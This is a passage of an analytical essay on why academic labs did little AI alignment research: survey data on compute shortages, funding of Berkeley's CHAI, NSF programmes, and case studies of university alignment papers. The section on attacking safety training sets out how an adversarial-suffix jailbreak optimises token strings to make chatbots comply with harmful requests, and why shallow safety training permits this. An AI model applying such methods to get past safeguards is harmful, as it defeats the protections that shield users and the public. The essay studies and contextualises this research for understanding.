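| Respondents | Language researchers in several parts of the world | AI researchers in the United States, in all fields |
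| Responses | 312 | 533, including 123 partial |
| Stopped by lack of compute | 57.4% could not run important experiments in the past year | About 57% rejected at least one project in the past two years |
| Changed plans for lack of compute | Not asked | 76% revised projects at least sometimes |

The findings differ mostly because the questions were different. Lee and colleagues asked whether lack of compute had got in the way at any point in the past year. Gelles and colleagues also asked about people and data, and found that shortages of these led researchers to reject or abandon projects more often than shortages of compute did.

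The populations also differ, since many of CSET's respondents worked on computer vision, robotics or other subjects in which large language models were not yet a standard tool. Gelles and colleagues noted that language modellers might have unusual needs, but had too few of them to draw firm conclusions. Musser, the lead author of CSET's first report on the survey, argued in an opinion article that policy should serve the whole AI field, not just "a few important but anomalous language models". That is reasonable for general AI policy, but the field-wide average is a poor guide for research on those models.

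Both samples may be unrepresentative. Fewer than 2% of the people CSET contacted responded, and the resulting bias could make the shortage look smaller than it was. CSET collected another 47 responses through professional networks and found that including them did not change its core results, but those people had also chosen to take part. Lee and colleagues' survey came from a working group on efficient language research, and people frustrated by a lack of GPUs may have been more willing to answer it, which could make the shortage look larger.

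Both surveys also came before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Most of CSET's respondents expected compute to matter no more for AI progress over the next ten years than it had over the past ten. Many academics who had no plans to work on large language models in mid-2022 had probably changed their minds by mid-2023.

### Projects that researchers never considered

Gelles and Kinoshita expected to find more concern about compute among academics than they did. In a 2024 AIhub interview, *Is compute the binding constraint on AI research?*, they explained that academics without much compute had already adapted by settling into subfields and projects that needed less. One survey respondent described doing this deliberately, and thought there were "several lifetimes worth of projects" that needed no more compute.

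Surveys of current projects can miss most of a compute shortage, because some researchers who cannot afford the compute switch to other subjects. Imagine 100 professors, 40 of whom would like to study large language models. Thirty of them choose another subject because they cannot afford the compute, and the other ten carry on and struggle for GPUs. If all 100 are asked whether compute limits their current projects, only those ten will say yes, although the shortage has affected the work of 40.

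CSET's question about rejected projects would catch some of the thirty, but only if they had seriously considered a project in the previous two years. A professor who gave up on large models in 2019 would truthfully report no rejected projects since. The survey would also miss students who left research without publishing, because CSET found its academic respondents through their papers.

This effect matters especially for alignment research on large language models because the subject was new to most university labs. In 2021, a computer vision professor with an idea for studying how GPT-3 represents false statements would probably have dropped it well before it became a project that could be rejected. If asked what limited the lab's vision research, the professor might well have named a shortage of good students or data rather than compute.

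Adjustment also makes it harder to interpret the finding that heavy users worried most. Perhaps everyone else had given up on research that needed a lot of compute. Gelles and colleagues suggest that people drawn to compute-heavy methods naturally want more compute. In that case, a national computer might mainly help the researchers who already have the most, and widen the gap between them and everyone else.

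However, professors who never wanted to study large models would give the same answers as the thirty who gave up, so the survey neither rules out a large hidden shortage of compute nor provides evidence of one. To tell the two groups apart, researchers would need to ask professors what they would study if compute were free, or follow labs before and after they get more of it. For example, they could compare applicants who narrowly won a NAIRR allocation with those who narrowly missed one. If the winners moved into large-model research and the others did not, a lack of compute had been holding applicants back.

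### Evidence since ChatGPT

The 2024 survey of academic hardware measured the hardware researchers had more thoroughly than the research they had given up for lack of compute. In November 2026, *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) still called for surveys, interviews or workshops to find out how access to infrastructure and funding shapes research.

Allen and Taufer suspect the shortage is very uneven. From 2014 to 2023, researchers at the most research-intensive American universities made up about 71% of users of the national computing systems and used roughly three quarters of the computing time. Those universities also tend to have more staff to help professors write proposals. A professor with a heavy teaching load at another university may have no time to apply for a free machine.

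Money for people has also become harder to get. The NSF's total funding held steady in the 2025 fiscal year, but the agency made about 20% fewer new grants and funded 19% of proposals, down from 26%.

Prolific's *What AI practitioners told us about the real bottleneck in AI development* reports a survey that asked AI practitioners about the biggest bottleneck in AI safety and alignment. Human feedback was the most common answer, at 30%, followed by evaluation at 24%, gaps in theory at 22%, and compute and other resources at 15%. Prolific sells access to people who provide human feedback, so it has an interest in this result, but the result is plausible given how much the labels for InstructGPT would have cost. However, respondents at companies may already have had plenty of GPUs.

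## Whether reluctance about the topic kept alignment research out

Before 2019, hardly any alignment research involved large language models. Most of it was theory or small experiments, which an ordinary computer science department could afford. If compute had been the only obstacle, government-funded labs should have done a lot of alignment research in those years and stopped once the models became expensive. They did some, but a private donor paid for the best-known academic centre.

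### A game between a human and a robot

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), an influential alignment paper of the period, came from a public university, UC Berkeley. It describes a game in which a human and a robot both score points when the human's goal is met, but only the human knows the goal. The robot has to infer it from what the human does.

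In one example, the human wants paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ points and a staple 1 − θ, where θ is a number between 0 and 1 that the robot doesn't know. The human makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples. Someone working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02 points, instead of one of each, worth 1 point. But a robot that sees two staples, and assumes the human is simply doing the job as well as possible, learns only that θ is below 0.5. If it thought all values equally likely at the start, its average guess is now 0.25, so it makes 90 staples:

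90 × 0.51 = 45.9

If the human makes one of each, and the robot takes this as a hint that the two are worth about the same, it makes 50 of each:

50 × 0.49 + 50 × 0.51 = 50

The human gives up 0.02 points to teach and gains 4.1. Many earlier methods for learning goals from behaviour missed this gain because they assumed that people act efficiently. The result can be worked out without a computer, and the paper's experiment, in which a simulated robot learns which squares of a grid are valuable, needs very little computing power.

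The acknowledgements list public money from DARPA, the US military's research agency, and from an NSF fellowship. They also list the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, and Berkeley's new alignment centre. So government money did support alignment theory in 2016. But fellowships usually support a student more than a project, so this one is weak evidence that the NSF wanted to fund the topic.

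More hardware would not have taken the idea much further. The known method for solving the game had to consider every way of assigning an action to each preference the human might have. Five actions and ten possible preferences give 5^10, or nearly ten million, combinations at each step, and twenty preferences give about 95 trillion. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, also from Berkeley, removed this exponential growth by reformulating the problem in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018).

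### Learning from human preferences

The method that OpenAI later used for InstructGPT also needed few resources at first. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. They fitted a reward model to the choices and used it to train simulated robots and game-playing agents. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour.

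Christiano and colleagues put the compute for one run on an Atari game at about $25, for a day on a single GPU. The 5,000 or so human judgements took about five hours and would have cost $36 at the US minimum wage. Their main Atari results cover seven games, with about 13 runs each:

7 × 13 × $25 ≈ $2,300

That is 7% of the $32,500 for compute in the sample NSF budget. Even allowing for failed runs and further tests, a university lab could have paid for the experiment.

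The researchers worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and they thanked the two companies but no grant agency. But they acknowledged that their algorithm followed the same basic approach as work from 2012 and 2014 by Riad Akrour, Michèle Sebag and others at a French public laboratory. A PhD student at the University of Texas at Austin had also written a thesis on learning from human feedback. The OpenAI and DeepMind researchers made the method work with modern neural networks on much harder tasks, such as controlling robots with dozens of degrees of freedom, compared with four in the French experiments.

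Publicly funded researchers had the idea several years earlier and could have afforded the later experiment, so lack of compute is a poor explanation for why companies ran it first. Expertise is a better one, since DeepMind and OpenAI had hired many of the specialists in this kind of training, and AI researchers in CSET's survey rated talent above compute. Motivation may have mattered too. Christiano and colleagues wanted a way to give powerful AI systems complex human goals, whereas much of the university work aimed to make training robots and game-playing programs more convenient.

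### Who paid for Berkeley's centre

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of one of the most widely used AI textbooks, launched the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in 2016. Most of the money came from a donor-funded grant-maker that had made risks from advanced AI a priority. Open Philanthropy (2016) recommended $5,555,550 over five years and published its reasons, which include a list of Russell's other funding:

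| Source | Approximate amount |
|---|---|
| Leverhulme Trust, a British charity | $1,500,000 over ten years |
| Future of Life Institute | $340,000 |
| DARPA | $280,000 |

The US government supplied 13% of this total. Most of the money was already committed or soon would be, and Russell would not have announced a centre without a lot more funding. He had also applied to the NSF for a grant of $7 million to $10 million, but a decision was months away and such grants were very competitive. Open Philanthropy knew of nobody else likely to give a substantial sum soon.

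CHAI's proposed topics included learning human values from text and video, the effect of human inconsistency on those values, and trade-offs between people. In 2016 a professor and good students could study most of these problems with little computing power, but the centre lacked the money to pay them.

In November 2019, Open Philanthropy recommended another $200,000 for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)* (2019). Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* (2021) lists the January 2021 renewal at $11,955,246 over five years, a figure it says the funder updated in 2024. The three grants total $17.7 million, enough for 35 small NSF grants at the 2019 limit.

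The NSF could have afforded such a centre. Its budget document *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* puts its AI spending in the 2019 fiscal year at $465 million, and CHAI's first grant averaged $1.1 million a year, or 0.24% of that. But Russell's application is evidence that at least one senior academic was willing to ask the government for money, and the rejection of one proposal in a very competitive programme would reveal little about an agency's attitude to the subject. Open Philanthropy also had some reason to stress that nobody else would pay, because its case for the grant depended partly on that.

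### Small language models after 2019

Researchers could still study language models cheaply after GPT-2. In 2018, Google had released BERT, a model with at most 340 million parameters that anyone could download and run on a gaming GPU. Many language researchers studied such models.

Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, surveyed people who had recently published at least two papers in the field's main venues. Of the 327 qualifying respondents, 73% were academics, and 31% listed interpretability and analysis among their subfields for the previous three years. Only machine learning for language was more common. The survey ran in May and June 2022, so nearly all this work came before outside labs could get a model of GPT-3's size. If the respondents were typical of the 6,323 people who qualified, almost 2,000 researchers had worked on interpretability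 or analysis. They may not have been, because only about 5% answered and many heard about the survey on Twitter.

Not all of this was alignment research. The same kind of probe can test whether BERT represents the grammar of a sentence or whether a model represents a statement as false, but only the second use is much help in catching a model that misleads people. Still, academics had developed the tools. *Transformer* reports that language researchers later became frustrated with newcomers from the AI safety community because they felt the newcomers kept rediscovering existing methods.

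Work on robustness was also common. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in autumn 2019. They defined AI safety broadly, as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at following their operators' intentions. About 15% of respondents chose "very familiar", which the survey defined as having worked on the topic. If the same share applied to all 3,030 people contacted, about 450 would have worked on AI safety, though people who cared about it may have been more likely to reply.

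It is hard to say who paid for all this research, but public agencies probably funded much of it, since most foundation-model papers from 2022 to 2024 that named a type of funder had government money. Donors were more important for research labeled as alignment, such as CHAI's. A lab that studied robustness or interpretability under those names could apply for ordinary grants without having to persuade a reviewer that advanced AI might be dangerous.

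### How much of the related work counts

Gavin Leech, an AI researcher, argued around 2020 that academia's contribution to AI safety was large once related work was included. Leech estimated that 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists worked on AI. Even if only a small part of their research helped with alignment, it could add up to as much as the few people who worked on alignment explicitly. Leech calculated the relevant share of academic AI research as

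relevant share = (C × V × L) + (S × L)

C is the share of research that aims to make AI more capable, and S is the share that aims to make current systems safe. V is the part of capability research that also makes current systems safer, and L is the part of current safety research that will also help align much more advanced systems.

Some made-up values show how the argument works. If C is 80%, V is 10%, S is 5% and L is 10%, the relevant share is

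(0.8 × 0.1 × 0.1) + (0.05 × 0.1) = 1.3%

or about 1,170 of 90,000 academics. Leech assumed that related work was 80% less useful than work aimed directly at alignment, which reduces 1,170 people to the equivalent of 234. By comparison, a review of explicit alignment and safety research for 2019 covered about 110 researchers. Leech was confident that the academic contribution was notable but not in any particular number.

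The result depends heavily on the discount. One critic thought that researchers who didn't have the long-term problem in mind might lose anywhere from 10% to 98% of their usefulness. At 98%, the same 1,170 academics would be worth 23 dedicated researchers. Others argued that the hardest parts of alignment need focused attention, so people working on something else will seldom solve them. Leech's own examples gave this argument some support. Leech listed nine useful academic contributions from two decades, but thought dedicated researchers had produced two more significant ones in 2019 alone.

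Critics also objected that Leech stretched the definition of safety. For instance, Leech's method gives some credit to formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets a written specification, because it might help later. Universities are good at this work. But nobody can yet write a formal specification of "does not manipulate its user", so there is nothing to prove, even though formal verification sounds like what a dangerous system would need. The critics would give such work little credit until somebody has worked out what to specify.

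Universities did plenty of safety research with the grants and machines they had, if the term is defined broadly, so there is less of a gap to explain. A narrow definition leaves a large gap, but much of the missing research was theory, which needed almost no compute. Under either definition, a shortage of compute is therefore a weak explanation for this period, except for experiments on the largest models. Leech also guessed that perhaps a third of explicit alignment work took place at universities, so academics did not avoid it entirely.

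### What academics remember

David Krueger told Transformer that most academics in computer science departments had thought alignment "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard's Kempner Institute, similarly told the publication that their suspicion was like what people feel towards someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". Adam Gleave, who founded the safety non-profit FAR.AI, put more weight on resources, telling Transformer that academic computer science was "not structured to support" the training of frontier models.

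These accounts are compatible, because Gleave was talking about building frontier models, while Krueger and Saphra were talking about what colleagues thought of a subject. Krueger and Saphra's explanation better fits the years before 2019, when alignment researchers had no frontier language models to train.

The distrust was mutual. In 2023 Krueger listed the reasons that safety researchers outside universities gave for not publishing in the usual machine-learning venues. They said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write such papers, and were too busy. A professor who read only conference papers would have missed much of their research and might reasonably have concluded that none existed.

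Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which also funded CHAI. The article's claim that federal agencies had little interest in alignment research makes that donor's grants look more necessary. However, its main criticism is of the insular community the donor supports, so it doesn't read like publicity for the funder. The article relies on testimony from only a few people, all close to the subject, and surveys are a better guide to what the average researcher thought.

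### Surveys of machine-learning researchers

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, surveyed authors from two leading machine-learning conferences in 2016, and 82% of respondents worked in academia. The survey summarised Russell's argument that a highly capable AI system may pursue exactly the goal it is given, with terrible results if that goal leaves out something people care about. It then asked how important the problem was and how valuable it was to work on now. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) put almost identical questions to a new group of authors in summer 2022.

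| Answer | 2016 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Russell's argument points to at least a moderately important problem | 70% | 82% |
| Working on it now is less valuable than working on other AI problems | 63% | 40% |
| Working on it now is equally valuable | 28% | 33% |
| Working on it now is more valuable | 8% | 27% |
| It is harder than other AI problems | 33% | 57% |
| Society should give AI safety research more priority | 48% | 69% |

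Most of the 2016 respondents thought the alignment problem was real and at least moderately important, but they thought something else was a better use of their time. A professor who held this view would not have worked on alignment even with unlimited GPUs.

AI Impacts interpreted the 2016 answers more favourably, as broad support for the case for AI safety, and pointed out that a third of researchers considered the problem at least as valuable to work on as other problems. Both readings are fair, but respondents can say what society should do without having to act on it themselves. The question about the value of working on the problem is closer to the choice a researcher makes.

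A research field doesn't need majority support, either. If the 8% who ranked the problem above others were typical of the 1,634 authors whom Grace and colleagues contacted, there were about 137 such people at two conferences, more than the roughly 110 researchers in the 2019 review that Leech used. Some presumably had other commitments or didn't know how to start. A student may need an adviser who knows the subject and a question specific enough for a thesis, and before 2019 few departments could offer either.

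Opinion shifted towards giving safety more priority between 2016 and 2022, though it isn't clear when. The 2019 survey found that 68% wanted more priority for safety, a much higher share than in 2016, but Zhang and colleagues had broadened the definition of safety and warn that this may explain the difference. AI Impacts returned to the 2016 definition in 2022 and found 69%.

In Michael and colleagues' 2022 survey of language researchers, 58% agreed that understanding artificial general intelligence and its risks should be a significant priority for the field, and 36% thought it plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century as bad as nuclear war. Respondents also guessed how others would answer, and their guesses about artificial general intelligence were about right. By 2022, then, there was probably no large hidden majority who wanted to study these risks but kept quiet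 because they overestimated their colleagues' hostility.

Attitudes changed only partly. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), 54% of respondents called Russell's problem very important or among the most important in the field, but respondents still did not generally think it was more valuable to work on than other problems.

### What the NSF was willing to fund

The NSF's calls for proposals did not exclude alignment. NSF describes its Robust Intelligence programme as open to all matters of learning, abstraction and inference that intelligent behaviour requires, which is broad enough to include alignment. In a 2015 letter, NSF also invited research on a safety-related topic, intelligent systems that monitor and assess themselves, but told applicants to send their proposals to the regular Robust Intelligence competition rather than a separate one.

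NSF's *National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research Institutes* (2019) announced the agency's first competition for large AI institutes in October 2019. "Trustworthy AI" was one of six themes, according to a summary by the University of Akron. The institute that won under this theme in 2020 studied trustworthy AI for weather, climate and coastal oceans, which was a legitimate use of the term but very different from CHAI's research. A later NSF call also listed trustworthy AI, and neither call had a theme that mentioned alignment by name.

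An applicant could thus ask for money to study alignment but had to present it as something else, and then convince reviewers from the field. Suppose that the NSF had picked three reviewers at random from the people who answered the 2016 survey. The chance that none of them thought Russell's problem less valuable than other AI problems would have been

0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37 ≈ 5%

With the 2022 answers, it would have been about 22%. In practice, programme officers look for reviewers who know the subject, and a reviewer can admire a proposal without sharing its priorities, so the true odds were better. But the NSF turns down most proposals, and one unenthusiastic review can be enough to get a good one rejected. Researchers who expected such a review had a reason to write about robustness instead.

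In 2023 the NSF opened a programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, partly with money from Open Philanthropy, to fund research on machine-learning safety. It offered grants but no new supercomputer, so the agency could evidently support a safety topic just by asking for proposals on it.

### Whether interest was low because there was nothing to study

A defender of the compute explanation can accept all this and reply that the compute shortage partly caused the lack of interest. In 2016, warnings about highly advanced AI concerned something that didn't exist. If universities had been able to train their own GPT-3, more of their researchers might have seen the problem for themselves.

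Some of the people most committed to alignment thought they needed stronger models. *What just happened?*, a critical history by a former OpenAI employee, describes how Dario Amodei pushed OpenAI to build GPT-2 and GPT-3, arguing in part that alignment researchers needed a model that could have a real conversation about human values. A colleague, Geoffrey Irving, recalled that the team had struggled to get language models to follow instructions until it decided to make them stronger. The same history says that OpenAI's research on how performance improves with scale did a lot to convince academics that very general AI was plausible. Its author suspects that alignment also served as an excuse for building more powerful AI.

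The surveys support part of this reply. Between 2016 and 2022, the share of researchers who thought alignment was less valuable than other problems fell from 63% to 40%, and the most obvious change in AI over those years was the arrival of models like GPT-3. But universities still lacked the compute to build such models. Many academics apparently became more interested after reading about large models or trying them through an API, without being able to train one or look inside it. The existence of capable models seems to have mattered more than whether academics had their own.

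Compute limits are a weaker explanation for the years before GPT-3. No plausible NSF budget would have given a professor a convincing language model in 2016, because nobody yet knew how to build one. The explanation is stronger for 2020 to 2022, when such models existed but few academics could examine their weights. Hands-on access might have raised interest faster than reading about the models did.

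Different people answered the survey each time, which weakens the comparison. The 2022 respondents had published in 2021, and many had probably entered the field after language models became exciting. AI Impacts also sent its survey to people who had completed the 2016 or 2019 ones, to compare the same individuals over time. Access probably created some of the interest if those people changed their minds mainly after they began working with large models, but probably didn't if those without access changed just as much.

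Another test would compare academics with researchers at companies that had large models in 2020 and 2021. Both groups read the same papers, but only the company researchers could experiment freely on the models. A faster rise in interest in alignment among them would support the reply, provided that both groups started with similar views and the company researchers had not joined because they were already interested in alignment.

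The NSF's records would be the most useful evidence of who was reluctant. The agency does not publish the proposals it declines, but it could report how many it received on alignment each year from 2016 to 2022, how reviewers scored them and how much compute they requested. Many good proposals with poor scores would point to reluctant reviewers. Few proposals, even for theory that needed no compute, would mean that most professors had never wanted to try or had not expected to succeed. If applicants proposed experiments on large models and reviewers liked the ideas but doubted that a university could carry them out, the shortage of compute would have been the main obstacle.

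## What university labs did once large models could be downloaded

Academics had already built a small field, known as BERTology, around BERT, a language model that Google had paid to train and released in 2018. Besiroglu and colleagues searched NeurIPS conference papers for BERT and two close relatives, and counted those that actually used or studied one of the models. The number more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, to 65 papers, or about 3% of the conference. NeurIPS grew by about 60% in those two years, so the share of papers on these models roughly doubled.

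Pretraining the larger versions of BERT could already cost too much for an academic project, so BERT's release gave many labs a model they could not have made themselves. The paper count includes papers by company researchers, though, and most of the work was unrelated to alignment.

The release of OPT and BLOOM in 2022 repeated the experiment on a larger scale. A lab that downloaded one of them avoided about $2.5 million in pretraining costs at 2022 prices, while the NSF's limit for a small grant stayed at $600,000. If the cost of pretraining had been keeping academics out of alignment research, they should have started doing more of it soon after these releases.

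### Smaller and better models

OPT-175B and BLOOM were too big for most labs to run. LLaMA, which Meta released to researchers in February 2023, was much easier to use. It came in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. Somebody then leaked the weights publicly within about a week. The 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most of the tests Meta reported. Its weights take up 26 gigabytes, compared with 350 for GPT-3, so it fits on a single data-centre GPU.

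Llama 2 followed in July 2023. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* calls its 70-billion-parameter version the first open model to approach the frontier. For alignment researchers, the chat versions mattered at least as much as the size. The original OPT and BLOOM were base models, whereas Meta had trained Llama 2's chat versions on human feedback to be helpful and to refuse dangerous requests. Academics could now look inside a model trained this way and compare it with the same model beforehand.

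### Five papers from university labs

The five papers discussed here were hand-picked. All are well known and come from leading research universities, so they give an idea of what a lab could do with free model weights, but not of how many labs did it.

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find out what a model represents as true, whatever it writes. The work was led from UC Berkeley. They took a yes-or-no question, added "Yes" to one copy and "No" to another, and recorded the numbers inside the model for each. They then trained a probe that turns those numbers into a probability that the statement is true. The probe received no correct answers. Training only pushed it to be consistent, by minimising

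(p₁ − (1 − p₂))² + min(p₁, p₂)²

where p₁ is the probability for the "Yes" copy and p₂ for the "No" copy. The first term is small if the two add up to one. A probe could achieve that by always answering 0.5, so the second term penalises it for sitting on the fence. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a total of 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

Across six models and ten datasets, the probe was about four percentage points more accurate on average than asking the model directly. It also stayed accurate when misleading prompts made a model's own answers worse. The largest models had 11 billion parameters. Running 100,000 statements of 100 tokens each through a model of that size takes about 40 minutes on an A100, and would have cost about $2 in 2022.

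However, other features besides truth are consistent in this way. The method first removes the most obvious difference between the two copies, which is that one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that the next most prominent difference need not be knowledge. Researchers at Google DeepMind had shown this by adding a random word, such as "banana", to some of the questions, after which the probe often detected the word instead of the truth. The experiment needed little compute, but its results were therefore hard to interpret, and more GPUs would not have solved that problem.

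### Training on preferences without a reward model

In *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues at Stanford reduced the computation needed for one of the main alignment methods. They found a way to train on human preferences without fitting a reward model or generating and scoring new text.

Ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback looks for a model that earns high rewards without moving too far from the model it started as, called the reference model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the formula for the best possible solution:

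π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the reference model gives answer y to prompt x, and π* is the same probability for the ideal new model. The reward is r, and β sets how strongly the method discourages change. Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Nobody can calculate it, because that would mean adding up every possible answer. But the formula can be turned round to give the reward:

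r(x, y) = β × log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β × log Z(x)

The probability that people prefer one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels out, which leaves

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−β(a − b))

where a is the logarithm of how many times likelier answer A is under the new model than under the reference model, and b is the same for answer B. A computer can read both directly from the two language models. Training then adjusts the new model's weights until the formula fits the choices that people made.

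Suppose β is 0.1 and both answers are 100 tokens long. If training makes each token of A about 10% more likely and each token of B about 10% less likely, a is about 10 and b is about −10. The exponent is then 0.1 × 20 = 2, and the formula predicts that people will choose A about 88% of the time, the same as for a two-point lead in reward.

The savings are large because the model never has to write new answers one token at a time. One of the Stanford experiments trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on about 170,000 conversations, each with two rated answers. Assuming 300 tokens per answer with its conversation, and 8 FLOP per parameter per token to cover both training and the reference model, that takes

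170,000 × 2 × 300 × 8 × (2.8 × 10^9) ≈ 2.3 × 10^18 FLOP

or about six A100-hours, worth less than $20. The simplicity matters too. A poorly trained reward model can spoil everything that follows, as *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) points out, and a small lab without engineers is better off with fewer parts to get wrong.

Rafailov and colleagues found that their method matched or outperformed reinforcement learning with almost no tuning. On summaries of online posts, GPT-4 preferred the method's output to the human-written summary about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for reinforcement learning. But their largest model had only 6 billion parameters, and they left open whether training for too long with their method also exploits flaws in the preferences.

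The lab also saved money on labels because Anthropic had published the 170,000 rated conversations. Direct preference optimization does not make new labels cheaper to collect.

### Attacking and testing safety training

Zou, Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere looked for text that would make a chatbot obey a harmful request. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) describes a program that adds a string of tokens to the request and repeatedly changes that string. The program uses the model's weights to work out which changes would make the model more likely to begin its reply with an agreeable phrase such as "Sure, here is", then tests hundreds of candidates and keeps the best.

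"Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models" (2023) describes an attack that adds a string of text to a prompt to get past a chatbot's safeguards. The attack was developed on open models, including Vicuna, a chatbot that university researchers had made from LLaMA. The same strings also worked on GPT-4 and other closed models. Testing 512 candidates of 100 tokens at each of 500 steps on a 7-billion-parameter model takes about one A100-hour, so the main requirement was access to the weights of a suitable chatbot.

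In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2025), Qi, Panda and colleagues at Princeton and Google DeepMind helped explain why such attacks work. They compared Llama 2's chat model with its base model token by token and found that safety training had mainly changed the first few tokens of the answer. If forced to begin with a few words of a harmful answer, the chat model often continued it. They then made the model harder to attack by fine-tuning it on examples in which a harmful answer turns into a refusal. This experiment requires the model's weights from before and after safety training, and companies rarely offer both versions through an API.

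*AxBench* (2025), by Wu, Arora and colleagues at Stanford, tested ways to detect or strengthen a concept inside a model. One of them was the sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a model's internal numbers into thousands of features, each ideally matching one concept. Safety researchers had hoped to use such features to spot or suppress dangerous behaviour. On two Gemma 2 models, simpler methods detected concepts better than sparse autoencoders did, and plain instructions in the prompt steered the output best.

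Google DeepMind had trained the autoencoders using more than 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3. That much compute would have cost around $500,000 at 2022 prices, so the Stanford group depended on free tools as well as free models, though it still reached an unfavorable conclusion about the autoencoders.

The memory figures in the table follow the earlier rules for running and training a model, and leave out intermediate results.

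| Work | Largest model whose weights it needed | GPU memory | Funders included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues, 2022 | 11 billion parameters | 22 GB to run | Open Philanthropy |
| Rafailov and colleagues, 2023 | 6 billion | 108 GB to train, with the reference model | US Office of Naval Research, Stanford |
| Zou and colleagues, 2023 | 13 billion | 26 GB to run | DARPA, US Army, NSF |
| Qi and colleagues, 2025 | 7 billion | 112 GB to train | NSF, OpenAI |
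| Wu and colleagues, 2025 | 9 billion | 18 GB to run | Google, Open Philanthropy |

None of this work needed a model as large as GPT-3, and four 80-gigabyte A100s have enough memory for the work in any row. Three of the five projects had US government funding, though for two of them it was partly military.

The two earliest papers both used GPT-J, which anyone could download from 2021, before OPT came out, so they depended little on the large releases of 2022. The attack on chatbots and the Princeton study are better evidence that newly released weights mattered, because no comparable safety-trained chatbot could be downloaded before 2023.

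### Why many researchers stayed with small models

Most interpretability papers still used weak models after better ones could be downloaded, which suggests that academics had not been waiting for the weights. In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) examined 184 interpretability papers from a recent review of the field. They scored the largest open model in each paper on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gets 25%. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% used models that scored below 40%.

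Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suggest that engineering and infrastructure may be part of the reason. They were introducing a service to remove those obstacles, and their 40% threshold makes the explanation less convincing. The smallest Llama 2 model scored about 45%, and its weights take up 14 gigabytes, so from mid-2023 a lab could pass the threshold with a good gaming card instead of a cluster.

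Some papers had presumably been under way for a year by then. Researchers also have a good reason to prefer small models, since a calculation is easier to trace through 12 layers than through 80. Much of this research could have gone ahead without the new releases.

### The National Deep Inference Fabric

For models too big for one lab, the NSF has funded a shared alternative, the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF). In 2024 the agency awarded Northeastern University $9 million to set it up, as much as 15 small grants at the $600,000 limit. NSF said that researchers in academia could not then see inside the leading language models. HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Large AI Systems* shows that the agency had committed $6.2 million of the award by October 2025.

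A researcher using NDIF writes an experiment in ordinary code on a laptop. The software, NNsight, turns the code into a short list of operations and sends the list to a server already running the model. The server feeds in the prompt, makes the requested changes as the model's layers process it, and returns only the results the researcher asked to keep. In one demonstration, three lines of code set three neurons in a Llama model to a high value, and the model then wrote "lie" instead of "truth".

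On an ordinary cluster, each student has to reserve GPUs and load a separate copy of the model, even for an experiment that takes a second. NDIF lets many people share one copy. In its developers' tests, NDIF was faster than a lab's own server for models with 3 billion parameters or more. It processed ordinary text about as fast as Petals, an earlier system that spreads a model over volunteers' computers. NDIF was much faster for experiments on the model's internals, because Petals had to send the model's activations to the user's computer and back.

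Anthropic had built a similar tool for its own researchers by 2021, about three years before academics got theirs.

The hardware is modest. NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box* lists one server with eight H200 GPUs and six servers with four older A40s each, for a total of 32 GPUs. The H200 server has 1,128 gigabytes of GPU memory. Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest models NDIF offers, takes 810 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. DeepSeek R1 takes about 670 gigabytes even at one byte per weight, so the server cannot hold both at once.

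NDIF counts more than 110 published papers and 1,200 members of its online forum. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* reports over 100 universities and labs. These figures overstate the use of the shared machines, because the papers include work with NNsight, which anyone can also run on their own GPUs. NDIF gives no breakdown by subject, so it is unclear how much of this work concerns alignment.

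Researchers need a US affiliation or collaborator to use the NSF-funded machines, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*. Open Philanthropy, a private donor, also supported six of the people who wrote the NNsight paper.

### The Center for AI Safety's cluster

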